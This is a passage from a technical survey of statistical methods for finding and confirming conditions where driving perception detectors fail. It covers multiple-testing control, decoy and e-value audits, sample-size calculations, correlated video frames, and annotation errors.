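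Eyuboglu and colleagues took a different approach to the same problem of unknown weaknesses. In some settings, they simulated a model's predictions and scattered errors at random outside the planted slice. This benchmark has no other real weaknesses to find, but a method still has to distinguish the planted weakness from the random errors.

The comparison between versions of GH-ESD's test has the same limitation. On the benchmark, the slope test reached an F-score of 0.77 and the Spearman version 0.78. This difference is not meaningful, because with 21 true slices, finding one more or one fewer changes recall by almost five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also found that the slope test scored 3.7% higher on average than a simple cutoff on the error rate and depended less on the threshold. The ranking could well be different in data with chance errors. They could check this by shuffling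 the errors among objects in the detectors' original output and running all three tests on the result. Every condition a test accepted would then be a false alarm.

### Retraining on a described weakness

A correct description should also help developers improve the detector. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person". They retrained a detector on bicycles, giving more weight to training images that fitted the description. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on the same images. But the weighted retraining also used a learning rate five times as high, so the model changed more at each step, which could explain some or all of the gain. Repeating the weighted retraining with an unrelated description and the same learning rate would show whether the description itself helped.

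Yan and colleagues retrained their person detector on training images that resembled eight weak groups the practitioners had saved. They chose the images by comparing them with either the failures themselves or VISLIX's written descriptions. Mean average precision rose from 0.754 to 0.788 with the failures and to 0.785 with the descriptions, while further training on the original data lowered it to 0.727. The descriptions were about as useful as the images for choosing training data. But Yan and colleagues measured the improvement on the same validation images that the groups came from, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

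## Limiting false alarms when many conditions are tested

None of the image searches described so far has a proven limit on false alarms for its whole list of conditions. Most methods with such a limit come from fairness auditing, which checks whether a model works worse for some groups of people than for others. A few newer ones come from audits of language models. The statistics carry over to perception data fairly directly, with slices in place of groups of people and missed objects in place of wrong predictions. However, the proofs assume that examples are independent, and successive frames of a drive are not.

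### Choosing comparisons after seeing the results

An engineer who picks out low sun from a chart of miss rates for 200 conditions and then tests only that condition has in effect compared all 200. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against this practice, known as HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). In *meval*, their toolbox for analysing medical-imaging models, the user sets a minimum group size and a maximum number of combined attributes. The toolbox then tests every group within those limits and applies Holm's rule to all the tests.

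To limit the number of tests, the software compares each group only with its opposite in every attribute. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. In driving data, it would compare bicycles at night with other objects by day. If darkness makes all objects harder to detect, bicycles at night would fail that comparison even if they were no harder to detect than cars at night. Separate comparisons with bicycles by day and with other objects at night would be more informative.

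In one of the toolbox's two case studies, a chest X-ray model classified ill patients as healthy more often in some racial groups than in others, but its AUC did not differ significantly between the groups. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, and the difference arose from applying the same decision threshold to all of them. A detector's extra misses at night could have a similar cause if its confidence in real objects often falls just below the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff at night would then recover many of the missed objects but also produce more false detections.

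### A bound that holds for every group at once

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a legitimate way to choose groups after seeing the data. For a group $G$, they define the disparity

$$\epsilon(G) = E[L \mid G] - \theta,$$

where $L$ is the loss (1 for a missed object and 0 for a detected one) and $\theta$ is a target such as the overall miss rate. Their method computes a lower bound on the disparity of every group in a collection, so that all the bounds are correct together with a probability of, say, 95%. Whenever all the bounds are correct, so is the one for the group that the auditor picks, whatever the reason for picking it. With 200 separate 95% bounds, about 10 would be wrong on average, and an auditor drawn to striking results would tend to pick those.

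The method finds the bounds by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the test set itself:

1. Draw as many examples as the test set contains, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. For each group, compute how far its disparity in the new dataset exceeds its disparity in the original, scaled for group size.
3. Keep the largest of these excesses.
4. Repeat the process several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the largest excesses stay below.
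5. Undo the scaling and subtract this margin from each group's observed disparity.

Like randomisation testing of a maximum, this method accounts for overlap between groups. But it doesn't require data in which nothing is wrong, and it remains valid when many groups are actually weak.

The auditor must fix the collection of conditions in advance, but it can be very large. For example, distances up to 100 metres in steps of 10 give 55 possible ranges. An engineer could compute bounds for all 55, look at the results, and then report only the range from 30 to 60 metres. The same approach would also solve SMART's problem of trying many cutoffs and keeping the one with the largest gap.

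Cherian and Candès tested the method on 4,000 simulated data points and a model whose prediction intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. They computed bounds for 1,275 ranges of the input variable. With 95% confidence, the intervals contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1. In other simulations, all bounds should have been correct together in 90% of runs. They were correct in 81% to 87% of runs with 100 to 400 examples, and in about 87% to 91% with 800 or 1,600. The guarantee is exact only for large samples, so when data is scarce, the true confidence level can be somewhat lower than the stated one.

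Without scaling, the bounds are useless for all but the largest groups. Scaling makes the margin shrink at the usual rate as groups get larger, but only for groups above a chosen share of the data, which Cherian and Candès set at 1%. Below that share, the margin widens quickly as groups get smaller. If the list also contains common conditions, a condition covering 0.1% of the objects gets a margin about 32 times as wide as the usual scaling would give. A perception team could avoid this by putting rare conditions of similar size on a separate list with its own part of the error budget.

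The same method can also give upper bounds, which Cherian and Candès use to certify that a model works adequately in a group. A certificate requires evidence that the detector is adequate in a condition, so failing to flag the condition as weak is not enough. For safety, certificates are arguably more useful than flags, because their error rate counts weak conditions that the audit wrongly clears.

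In the preprint of the same paper, Cherian and Candès (2023) extend the bounds from groups to changes in the mix of data, with an autonomous vehicle in diverse environments as their motivating example. The auditor gives each example a weight instead of including or excluding it. An engineer could weight recordings from a dry city so that their mix of weather resembles a rainy city's, and obtain a bound on the miss rate there. The recordings would still need to contain some rain, because weighting cannot add missing conditions.

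### Flagging groups with a limited share of false flags

Cherian and Candès regard a false flag as less harmful than a false certificate, so for flagging they limit only the false discovery rate. They compute a p-value for each group from the number of standard errors by which its disparity exceeds a tolerance, then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg rule.

Cherian and Candès's proof covers overlapping groups as long as the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an object was missed. A missed object that belongs to two slices raises both miss rates, and a detected one lowers both. The two rates therefore tend to rise and fall together, and the Benjamini-Hochberg rule still works under this kind of dependence. The proof also requires a target known in advance, such as a miss rate of 5% from a specification. If the target is instead the average of the same test set, a night miss rate above the average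 implies a day miss rate below it, and the proof no longer applies, although Cherian and Candès expect the rule to work in practice.

Cherian and Candès tested the flagging method on models that predict income from Californian census data, with 89 groups defined by age, race and gender. The false discovery rate was at most 4.5%, well below the limit of 10%. The published results don't include how many of the truly weak groups were flagged, which matters because a method that flags almost nothing would also have a low rate. In data on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, they looked for groups wrongly labelled high-risk at a rate more than five percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

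For rare driving conditions, the bootstrap p-value can be too large. The bootstrap estimates the standard error from the slice itself, and a slice with many misses also has a large standard error. If the detector misses 9 of 40 objects, the miss rate is 22.5% with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. This is 2.65 standard errors above the usual miss rate of 5%, so the bootstrap p-value is 0.004. The exact binomial p-value is 0.00013, about 30 times smaller. With the exact p-value, a single weak condition among 200 needs nine misses to pass the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, but with the bootstrap p-value it needs 13. If the true miss rate is 15%, the chance of detecting the weakness is 14% with the exact p-value and less than 1% with the bootstrap p-value.

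### Empirical likelihood and its conditions

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a method that gives every example a weight. Equal weights reproduce the observed miss rate. To reproduce a lower rate, the method has to shift weight from missed objects to detected ones, and the size of the shift measures how badly the data fit that rate. For yes-or-no outcomes, the test statistic simplifies to

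$$T = 2n\left[x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of objects in the slice, $x$ is the observed miss rate and $y$ is the highest acceptable rate. If $x$ is no higher than $y$, $T$ is zero. This is twice the Berk-Jones score from the subset scan. For 9 misses in 40 objects and an acceptable rate of 5%, $T$ is 14.5 and the p-value is 0.00007. That is somewhat too small, but much closer to the exact 0.00013 than the bootstrap's 0.004.

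The theorem that limits the share of false flags requires independent examples, a known target, and groups that do not overlap. As the dataset grows, each group must also keep at least some fixed share of the data and some variation in its outcomes. The group's number of examples then grows in proportion to the dataset, which makes the large-sample formula accurate. The theorem does not specify how many examples are enough, so it provides little assurance about a condition with 40 objects in a dataset of 200,000.

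Driving conditions also overlap, as night and rain do. Cherian and Candès' argument for yes-or-no outcomes probably applies here too, since both kinds of p-value fall as the miss rate rises. However, Tang and colleagues prove the result only for groups that don't overlap.

One experiment compared empirical likelihood with the bootstrap on simulated regression data with 2,000 to 8,000 examples in 2, 5 or 10 equal groups. Confidence regions meant to be correct 95% of the time were correct 94% to 95% of the time with empirical likelihood and 89% to 93% with the bootstrap. With 4,000 examples and 10 groups, the full set of simulations took 28 minutes with empirical likelihood, 50 minutes with the bootstrap, and about two seconds with a simplified version of empirical likelihood. The groups contained at least 200 examples on average, so the experiment did not test either method on rare groups.

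The certificates from Tang and colleagues are less convincing. They certify a model as fair when the data fail to show a disparity, which is more likely with a small sample. If a model misses 15% of objects in one condition, three times the usual rate, and an analyst tests that condition alone with 40 objects, the model would still be certified about 43% of the time.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, instead treats any disparity up to a chosen tolerance as acceptable. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the test would not flag the earlier example's rise in miss rate from 5.0% to 5.5%, however many objects the test set contained. One version of the test strictly limits false alarms, for use in formal decisions. Two others allow more false alarms near the tolerance but overlook fewer violations, which suits a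 first search for triggering conditions.

The follow-up also requires the error in an estimated target to be negligible, whereas the earlier paper allows the ordinary sampling error of an average. This difference matters only for large slices. When a slice makes up half of the data, the variance of its gap to the overall average is only about half what the earlier paper's formula assumes, so the test is too cautious. For a slice with 0.2% of the data, the effect is negligible.

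### Decoy conditions

A more intuitive way to set a threshold is to add conditions known to be meaningless, called decoys, and count how many the model appears to be weak on. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a procedure that does this for language models. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout. To make a decoy, it picks a property from the list at random and shuffles its labels among the discovery examples. The decoy then covers as many examples as the original property but has no connection with the model's errors.

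JANUS then compares error rates with and without each property and looks for the smallest gap $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))} \le 0.10,$$

where $L$ is the number of real properties and $K$ the number of decoys, and $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ count how many of each have a gap of at least $\tau$. Suppose an audit has 200 driving conditions and 1,000 decoys. If 10 conditions and 15 decoys have gaps of at least 12 percentage points, about three of the 10 conditions would be there by chance, which is too many. If five conditions and two decoys reach 16 points, the estimate is 0.4 out of five, or 8%, and the five conditions go on to the holdout. There, the gap must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

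Repantis and colleagues tested JANUS on Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In one audit, the model had to find codes in 160 documents built by the researchers, some of which required a longer chain of lookups. JANUS confirmed six properties, five of them related to the longer chains. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule at the same 10% level selected the same six. On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, neither method identified any properties. The researchers conclude that decoys had no advantage over standard permutation tests.

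Shuffling the errors 50,000 times also gave a measure of false alarms, because any property a method reported on shuffled errors was a false finding. The table shows how often each method reported at least one.

| Audit | Properties | Decoys | Benjamini-Hochberg, before holdout | JANUS, before holdout | Benjamini-Hochberg, after holdout | JANUS, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed documents | 10 | 200 | 5.4% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
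| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 6.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

The high rate for LongBench v2 comes mostly from testing many properties against few decoys. A property always passes if its gap is larger than every decoy's, because the estimate is then zero. If the gaps of 41 meaningless properties and 100 decoys are independent and there are no ties, the largest gap belongs to one of the 41 properties with a probability of 41/141, or 29%. With 1,000 decoys, the measured rate before the holdout fell to 9.8%. With 100 decoys, an audit of 200 driving conditions would send at least one false condition to the holdout about two-thirds of the time, so such an audit would need thousands of decoys.

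Using a single threshold is also a problem for driving data. At a 5% miss rate, chance typically moves the rate of a 40-object slice by 3.4 percentage points, but that of a 4,000-object slice by only 0.3. Decoys of rare conditions would therefore raise the threshold for common ones. Dividing each gap by its standard error, calculated at the usual miss rate, would largely solve this.

JANUS also has low power in small samples. In simulations where a property raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed it 4% to 10% of the time, depending on the audit. Reaching 80% power required a difference of 36 to 37 points with the settings used for the constructed documents and MuSiQue, and 46 to 47 points with those used for LongBench v2. Repantis and colleagues say that their null results on the public benchmarks can't rule out moderate differences, and that JANUS doesn't guarantee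 any false discovery rate.

### Conditions proposed one after another

All of these audits begin with a complete list of conditions to test. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead studies searches in which a language model proposes a hypothesis about another model's behaviour, tests it, and uses the result to decide what to try next. Nobody knows at the start how many hypotheses there will be.

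Their method, DISCO, measures evidence with e-values. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds, so a large one is evidence against it. It works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. DISCO converts each p-value with the formula

$$E = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. If a second batch of data on the same hypothesis also gives 0.01, the analyst multiplies the two and gets 25. P-values can't be multiplied in this way and still be read as p-values.

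An e-value version of the Benjamini-Hochberg rule then selects the discoveries. With a limit of $K$ hypotheses, it accepts the $k$ largest e-values if the smallest of them is at least $K/(k\alpha)$. At a 5% level with $K = 200$, a single discovery needs an e-value of 4,000. The rule is valid under any dependence between the hypotheses, but the analyst must fix $K$ in advance. If the search covers only 50 hypotheses, setting $K = 200$ makes the requirement four times as strict as necessary.

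DISCO's contribution is to use the actual number of hypotheses tested. This isn't automatically valid, because early results influence how many more the search will try. DISCO limits that influence with four assumptions:

- Testing of a hypothesis stops when its e-value reaches a preset ceiling or after a preset number of batches.
- The program that picks the next hypothesis sees only the broad range each e-value falls in, not the tested model's answers.
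- The distribution of the p-values under the null hypothesis is known.
- Each answer from the tested model depends only on its input, not on earlier questions and answers.

The guarantee includes an allowance for false hypotheses that reach the ceiling by luck, and this allowance grows with the number of hypotheses. The experiments with generative models used a ceiling of 50 and up to three batches per hypothesis. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and evenly distributed p-values, a false hypothesis reaches that ceiling about 0.07% of the time. For 200 hypotheses, this adds up to 13.5%, more than the 5% budget, so a large audit would need a higher ceiling.

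Madras and colleagues tested text and image generators on five questions, such as when a model draws cats of a particular colour disproportionately often. They checked each claimed pattern with 100 new queries. When language models searched without statistical tests, at least 40% of their claimed patterns were false on average. Adding the e-value rule reduced the share of false patterns to about the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries. DISCO found more true patterns than the comparable methods with the same guarantee and number of queries.

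DISCO depends on fresh data, and Madras and colleagues leave open how to handle reused data or a hypothesis that changes during testing. A text generator can be given new questions indefinitely, but a set of recorded drives is finite, and the same rainy night would be used to test hypotheses about both rain and darkness. DISCO would therefore suit a driving simulator, or a fleet that keeps sending new recordings, better than a fixed test set.

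### An audit of 200 driving conditions

To compare the guarantees, suppose again that a test set has 200 conditions with 40 objects each and that the usual miss rate is known to be 5%. The model is weak only in low sun, where its true miss rate is 15%. The table assumes independent objects, a 5% level for every method, and enough decoys that their number doesn't affect the results. The e-value row uses a single batch and the most favourable $\kappa$, and omits boosting, a refinement that DISCO uses to make the rule less strict.

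| Method | What it promises | What it needs | Misses needed in 40 | Chance of finding low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm's rule, one-sided exact test | At most a 5% chance of any false alarm | A list fixed in advance | 9 | 14% |
| Simultaneous bootstrap bounds | At least a 95% chance that every bound is correct | A fixed collection and large samples | about 10 | 7% |
| Bootstrap flags | At most 5% false flags on average | Large samples and a known target | 13 | 0.4% |
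| Empirical-likelihood flags | At most 5% false flags on average | As above, and conditions that don't overlap | 9 | 14% |
| Decoys with a holdout | No guarantee, only an estimated share of false findings | Data split in two | 7 in one half of 20, then 3 or 4 in the other | about 1% |
| E-values | At most 5% false discoveries on average | A limit on the number of conditions | 11 | 3% |

Every method would probably fail to detect low sun. The choice of p-value method matters more here than the choice of error rate, because controlling the false discovery rate is no more lenient than Holm's rule when only one condition is weak. More data would help every method. With 120 objects per condition, the exact test would need at least 17 misses to flag low sun and would detect it 64% of the time, while the bootstrap flags would need at least 21 misses and would detect it 26% of the time.

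The methods would also overlook different conditions. If night raised the miss rate by eight percentage points, the other methods would easily detect this with thousands of objects, but JANUS would usually reject night because the increase is below its 10-point minimum. DISCO could find conditions outside the 200 listed, but it would overlook any that its language model didn't propose.

Certifying a condition would be even harder than flagging it. Suppose the engineers want to show that the miss rate in a condition is below 15%, using an exact test with Bonferroni's threshold for 200 conditions. They would need at least 52 objects without a miss, so 40 objects would be too few even if the detector found every one. With 150 objects, they could allow up to eight misses, and a condition with the usual 5% miss rate would pass about two-thirds of the time. An audit with 40 objects per condition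 would therefore leave nearly all 200 conditions neither flagged nor certified, and its most useful result might be a list of the conditions that need more recordings.

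## What the studies share, where they differ and what they assume

The audit of 200 driving conditions assumed that its objects were independent, had correct labels and resembled the traffic the vehicle would meet. Nearly all the methods in the table make the same three assumptions, although they differ in most other respects.

| Method | Unit tested | Null hypothesis | Conditions searched | Correction | Fresh data for the test | Who names the condition |
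|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch lidar study | Scene | Outcomes follow the experts' network | Every test scene | None | Random 20% of the same recordings | Experts, after viewing the scenes |
| Subset scan | Group of records | Records follow a learned network | All groups of similar records | Randomisation test of the maximum | Separate training data | Analyst, afterwards |
| Slice Finder | Slice of a table | Average loss is the same as in the rest | Open-ended | Alpha-investing | No | The table's columns |
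| SubROC | Slice of a table | No worse than random subsets of the same size and class mix | Up to 100 tested after the search | Benjamini-Yekutieli | Yes | The table's columns |
| SMART | Slice of a table | Average loss is the same as overall | A short list | Relies on the short list | In some experiments | Language model, beforehand |
| SWD | Object | None, ranks slices by score | 202 in BDD100k | None | No | Engineers, beforehand |
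| VISLIX | Missed or false detection | None, groups similar failures | All groups found | None | No | Language model, afterwards |
| Naming trial by Johnson and colleagues | Written description | None, requires a gap of 20 points | 136 descriptions | None | A wider sample of test images | Students, after viewing errors |
| GH-ESD | Object | Errors don't rise as objects fit the condition better | 102 proposed slices | None in the main version | No | Language model, before the test |
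| Audit by Cherian and Candès | Group | Disparity is within a tolerance | Any collection fixed in advance | Simultaneous bounds or Benjamini-Hochberg | Not needed | Auditor, beforehand |
| JANUS | Yes-or-no property | Property is unrelated to errors | 7 to 41 | Decoys | Yes | Researchers, beforehand |
| DISCO | Claim about behaviour | The claimed pattern is absent | Open-ended, up to a limit | E-values | Yes, new queries | Language model, during the search |

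A small p-value means different things in these studies because their null hypotheses differ. Slice Finder would report a known weakness such as heavy occlusion, while the lidar study's test would not. The lidar test is useful to engineers who have a good list of known weaknesses and want to find gaps in it. Engineers without such a list would do better to compare error rates first.

Several methods replace the significance test with a minimum gap in performance. *What could go wrong?* (2024), for example, accepts a sentence as describing a failure if average performance on the matching images is below the overall average by more than a set margin. A small slice can easily exceed such a margin by chance, just as it can exceed Slice Finder's minimum effect size. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a method for tabular data, guards against this by running a hypothesis test on each slice and requiring a minimum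 slice size.

The results also depend on whether errors are counted per image or per object. Zhang and colleagues marked a whole image as wrong if any box in it had an error, so that they could include FACTS, an older image-level method, in their comparison. At a 5% miss rate, about 10% of images with two cars would count as wrong, but 64% of images with 20 cars would. A search over images labelled this way would therefore favour dense traffic, much as the lidar study's scene rule can. Counting errors per object removes this bias, but makes it easier to forget that the 20 cars share one image.

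SubROC, JANUS and DISCO confirm each finding on examples that were not used in the search. None of the four studies of object detectors (the lidar study, SWD, VISLIX and GH-ESD) sets data aside for this purpose. Their findings are best treated as candidates that still need confirmation, particularly where someone named the condition after looking at the errors.

### How many objects a test needs

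Suppose a detector finds all 60 motorcycles that a test set contains at night. If its true miss rate for them is $p$ and the objects are independent, the probability of no misses is $(1-p)^{60}$. This probability falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

A perfect result on 60 objects therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 5%. With no misses among $n$ objects, the bound is approximately $3/n$. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 objects without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. One miss among the 60 motorcycles would raise the bound to 7.7%.

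Detecting an increase takes more data. Let $p_0$ be the usual miss rate and $p_1$ the higher rate that the test should detect. The test's cutoff has to lie far enough above $p_0$ to make false alarms rare and far enough below $p_1$ to make detection likely. In standard errors, these two distances are $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$, so

$$p_0 + z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}} = p_1 - z_\beta\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

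Solving for the number of objects gives

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

For a single one-sided test at the 5% level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the test needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.218 + 0.842 \times 0.300}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 150.$$

Bonferroni's rule for 200 conditions lowers the threshold to 0.00025 and raises $z_\alpha$ to 3.48, so the test needs about 410 objects. The normal approximation used here and for the uncorrected test slightly underestimates the number needed. The exact binomial test needs about 170 objects without the correction and 480 with it.

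The number of objects required depends far more on the size of the increase than on the number of conditions tested. By the same formula, testing 2,000 conditions instead of 200 would raise the requirement from 410 objects to about 520, while looking for a rise to 7.5% instead of 10% would raise it from 410 to about 1,540. So before collecting data, a team should decide how large an increase it needs to detect in each condition.

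A study would need 410,000 objects to get 410 examples of a condition that covers 0.1% of objects. The 187,544 nuScenes objects that Cao and colleagues analysed would contain about 188 examples, enough for one test planned in advance but far too few for a search through 200 conditions.

### Frames from the same drive

Successive frames in a driving recording show nearly the same scene. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes frames recorded 0.1 seconds apart as nearly identical. Its researchers kept two moments per second instead of 10 and removed trips to and from the route, which reduced 243,798 recorded moments to 31,269. Five cameras captured each moment, giving 156,345 images, but the five images of one moment share the same weather and light.

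Consecutive frames are most redundant when the vehicle stands still. *BLUE* (2026), which presents a driving model that combines images with language, thinned out stretches of training data in which the model's internal representation barely changed from one frame to the next. It kept roughly the square root of the number of frames in each stretch, so 600 frames at a red light would shrink to about 25. This removed about 15% of the training set. In a test set that kept all 600 frames, a pedestrian waiting at the light could count as 600 missed objects if a perception model missed them in every frame.

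To see how much information is lost, suppose the data consist of $k$ clips with $m$ frames each. Let the outcome of each frame (say, 1 if the detector misses a particular object and 0 if it finds it) have variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two frames of the same clip have correlation $\rho$. The sum of the outcomes in one clip has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms, so its variance is

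$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

If the clips are independent of each other, the average over all $n = km$ frames has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

If the frames were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of frames by it gives the number of independent frames that would carry the same information. For 20 clips of 50 frames with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.5 = 25.5$, so the 1,000 frames carry as much information as about 39 independent ones.

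Accounting for the correlation can make a statistically significant result non-significant. If the detector misses the object in 70 of the 1,000 frames and its usual miss rate is 5%, a binomial test that ignores the correlation gives a p-value of about 0.003. Allowing for the design effect raises it to about 0.3.

Recording more frames of the same clips adds little information. At a correlation of 0.5, 20 clips of any length are equivalent to at most 40 independent frames, and five frames from each clip, a tenth of the data, are already equivalent to 33. The formula assumes that all pairs of frames in a clip are equally correlated. Frames far apart in time are usually less alike, so long clips provide somewhat more information than the formula predicts.

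Whole drives also differ from one another. *Stream-based Active Learning by Exploiting Temporal Properties in Perception* (2023) uses images from A2D2, a dataset recorded in southern Germany with about 680 frames per drive. A neural network's representations of these images cluster by drive. If the errors in one of these drives also had a correlation of 0.5, its 680 frames would carry about as much information as two independent frames.

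Similar images don't always produce the same errors, though, because a detector may find a distant car in one frame and miss it in the next. An analyst therefore has to estimate the correlation from the detector's errors. With a 5% miss rate and clips of 50 independent frames, the clips' miss rates would have a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 9 points, the design effect is $(9/3.1)^2$, or about 8.5, and the correlation is about 0.15. The 1,000 frames are then equivalent to nearly 120 independent frames.

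A simpler approach is to treat the clip, or preferably the drive, as the unit in every random step:

- To get a standard error, draw 20 drives at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Compute the miss rate over all their frames, and repeat many times.
- To test whether rain matters, shuffle the label "rain" among the drives instead of among the frames.
- To set up a holdout, put each drive entirely into one part of the data.

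If an analyst splits the data by frame instead, a chance run of misses in one drive appears in both halves, so it looks like a real failure pattern when tested on the holdout.

Shuffling whole drives also can't give strong evidence about a condition that occurs in very few of them. If two of 20 drives are rainy, there are only 190 ways to choose two drives, so the p-value can't be smaller than 1/190, or about 0.005. At least four of the 20 drives must be rainy for any result to pass Bonferroni's threshold for 200 conditions, no matter how many frames each drive contains.

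This limit applies to conditions that everything in a drive shares, such as rain. Traffic density is similar because it describes a class of scenes more than a single car, as Adee and colleagues point out. Occlusion differs from car to car, so an analyst can compare hidden and visible cars within the same clip. These cars share the same weather, road and sensor, and the correlation between cars in the same clip makes the comparison more precise.

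### When the labels are wrong

A significance test compares the model's output with the labels and counts every disagreement as the model's error, even when the label is wrong. The lidar experts at Bosch came across eight labelling errors in the scenes they reviewed, and other driving datasets contain many more.

Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, traced one kind of annotation error to how lidars scan. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds per scan, during which a car at 30 metres per second moves three metres. The dataset gives one time for all the boxes in a scan, but annotators seem to have fitted each box to the laser points, which may have hit the car up to 100 milliseconds earlier or later. This puts the box ahead of or behind the car's true position at the given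 time.

To measure the errors, the researchers moved each box so that its path was physically plausible and the box fitted the laser points after allowing for the car's motion. They did this for 10 sequences from each of three datasets: Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and one of their own. The original boxes were off by up to 2.5 metres, mostly along the direction of travel. The error tended to grow with speed but did not depend on distance from the vehicle.

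Such an error can easily look like a model failure. Suppose a detector places its box exactly around a car 4.5 metres long, but the label is more than 1.5 metres too far forward. At the common overlap threshold of 0.5, the correct detection then counts as both a miss and a false detection. At a stricter threshold of 0.7, an error of 0.8 metres has the same effect.

In the MAN TruckScenes sequences, the errors along the direction of travel had a standard deviation of about 0.85 metres. If they were normally distributed around zero, about 8% of moving boxes would be off by more than 1.5 metres. A perfect detector would then appear to miss about 8% of moving cars of that length. Fast traffic would show up in a test as a weak condition, and more data would only make the p-value smaller.

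If the Bosch labels had the same flaw, it could also distort the result for traffic density, because cars usually drive more slowly in dense traffic.

Justo Miro and colleagues also tested how much such errors change a benchmark. They took the published Argoverse 2 labels as correct, added random errors of the size they had measured, and rescored the VoxelNeXt detector. Its average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0. On the original labels, it had led an earlier detector, FSD, by only 2.3 points. The drop may overstate the problem for the whole dataset, since the 10 Argoverse 2 sequences were the ones with the fastest traffic. The experiment also leaves out the possibility that a detector trained on misplaced boxes learns to misplace its own in the same way, and scores higher because the test labels contain the same errors.

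Labels can also be missing. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a program that ranks likely label errors. Fixy learns the usual size and speed of cars, trucks, pedestrians and motorcycles from existing labels. It then looks for unlabeled objects that have a plausible size and speed and that a detector follows consistently over several frames.

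A leading commercial firm had labelled the public Lyft dataset, yet Kang and colleagues found errors in 32 of its 46 validation scenes. Of Fixy's 10 highest-ranked candidates per scene, an average of 69% were real errors, compared with 39% for the better of two rankings based on handwritten rules. They also searched one 15-second scene from their own organisation's data exhaustively. The labellers had missed 24 objects entirely, and Fixy found 18 of them. That scene had failed an internal audit, so it may have more errors than most.

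Missing labels bias the miss rate downwards and the false-detection rate upwards. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians at night and the detector misses 20. The labellers overlook 15, including 10 that the detector also misses. The test set then contains 85 labelled pedestrians and 10 misses, a miss rate of 11.8% instead of 20%. The five unlabelled pedestrians that the detector found count as false detections. People and detectors probably both struggle with dark or half-hidden objects, so the miss rate may be most understated in the conditions that matter most. Fixy can't correct the understated miss rate because it starts from the detector's own boxes, so it can't find objects that both the labellers and the detector missed.

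Reviewers should check the labels before accepting that a slice is weak. Checking only the misses in that slice would introduce a bias, because every label error found there lowers its miss rate while the rest of the data stays uncorrected. Reviewers should instead check a random sample of objects from inside and outside the slice, without knowing which ones the detector missed. They should work from the raw recordings so they can also find unlabelled objects. Attributes, such as clothing colours assigned by CLIP, can also be wrong and need a separate check.

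### From the test set to the road

Even with perfect labels, a test set need not contain the same mix of conditions as the roads where the vehicle will drive. Urban roads, for example, supplied only 0.4% of the Bosch data. Suppose a detector misses 4% of cars on highways and 12% in cities. Its overall miss rate in such a dataset would be 4.0%. For a vehicle that encounters 30% of its cars in cities, it would be

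$$0.7 \times 4\% + 0.3 \times 12\% = 6.4\%.$$

A direct comparison of cities with highways doesn't depend on how much of the data comes from each, but a ranking of slices can. With the weight of 0.95 that Gannamaneni and colleagues used, SliceLine's formula gives the urban slice a score of −9.7 in the test set and +0.7 in the mix with 30% city traffic. SliceLine would therefore report the urban slice only in the second case, even though the detector performs equally badly in cities in both.

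If the team knows how common each condition is in operation, it can weight the miss rates accordingly. This corrects for conditions that are over- or underrepresented in the data, but not for recordings that cover only part of a condition. The rain in the Bosch recordings was probably light, for instance, so giving those recordings more weight would not show how the detector performs in a downpour.

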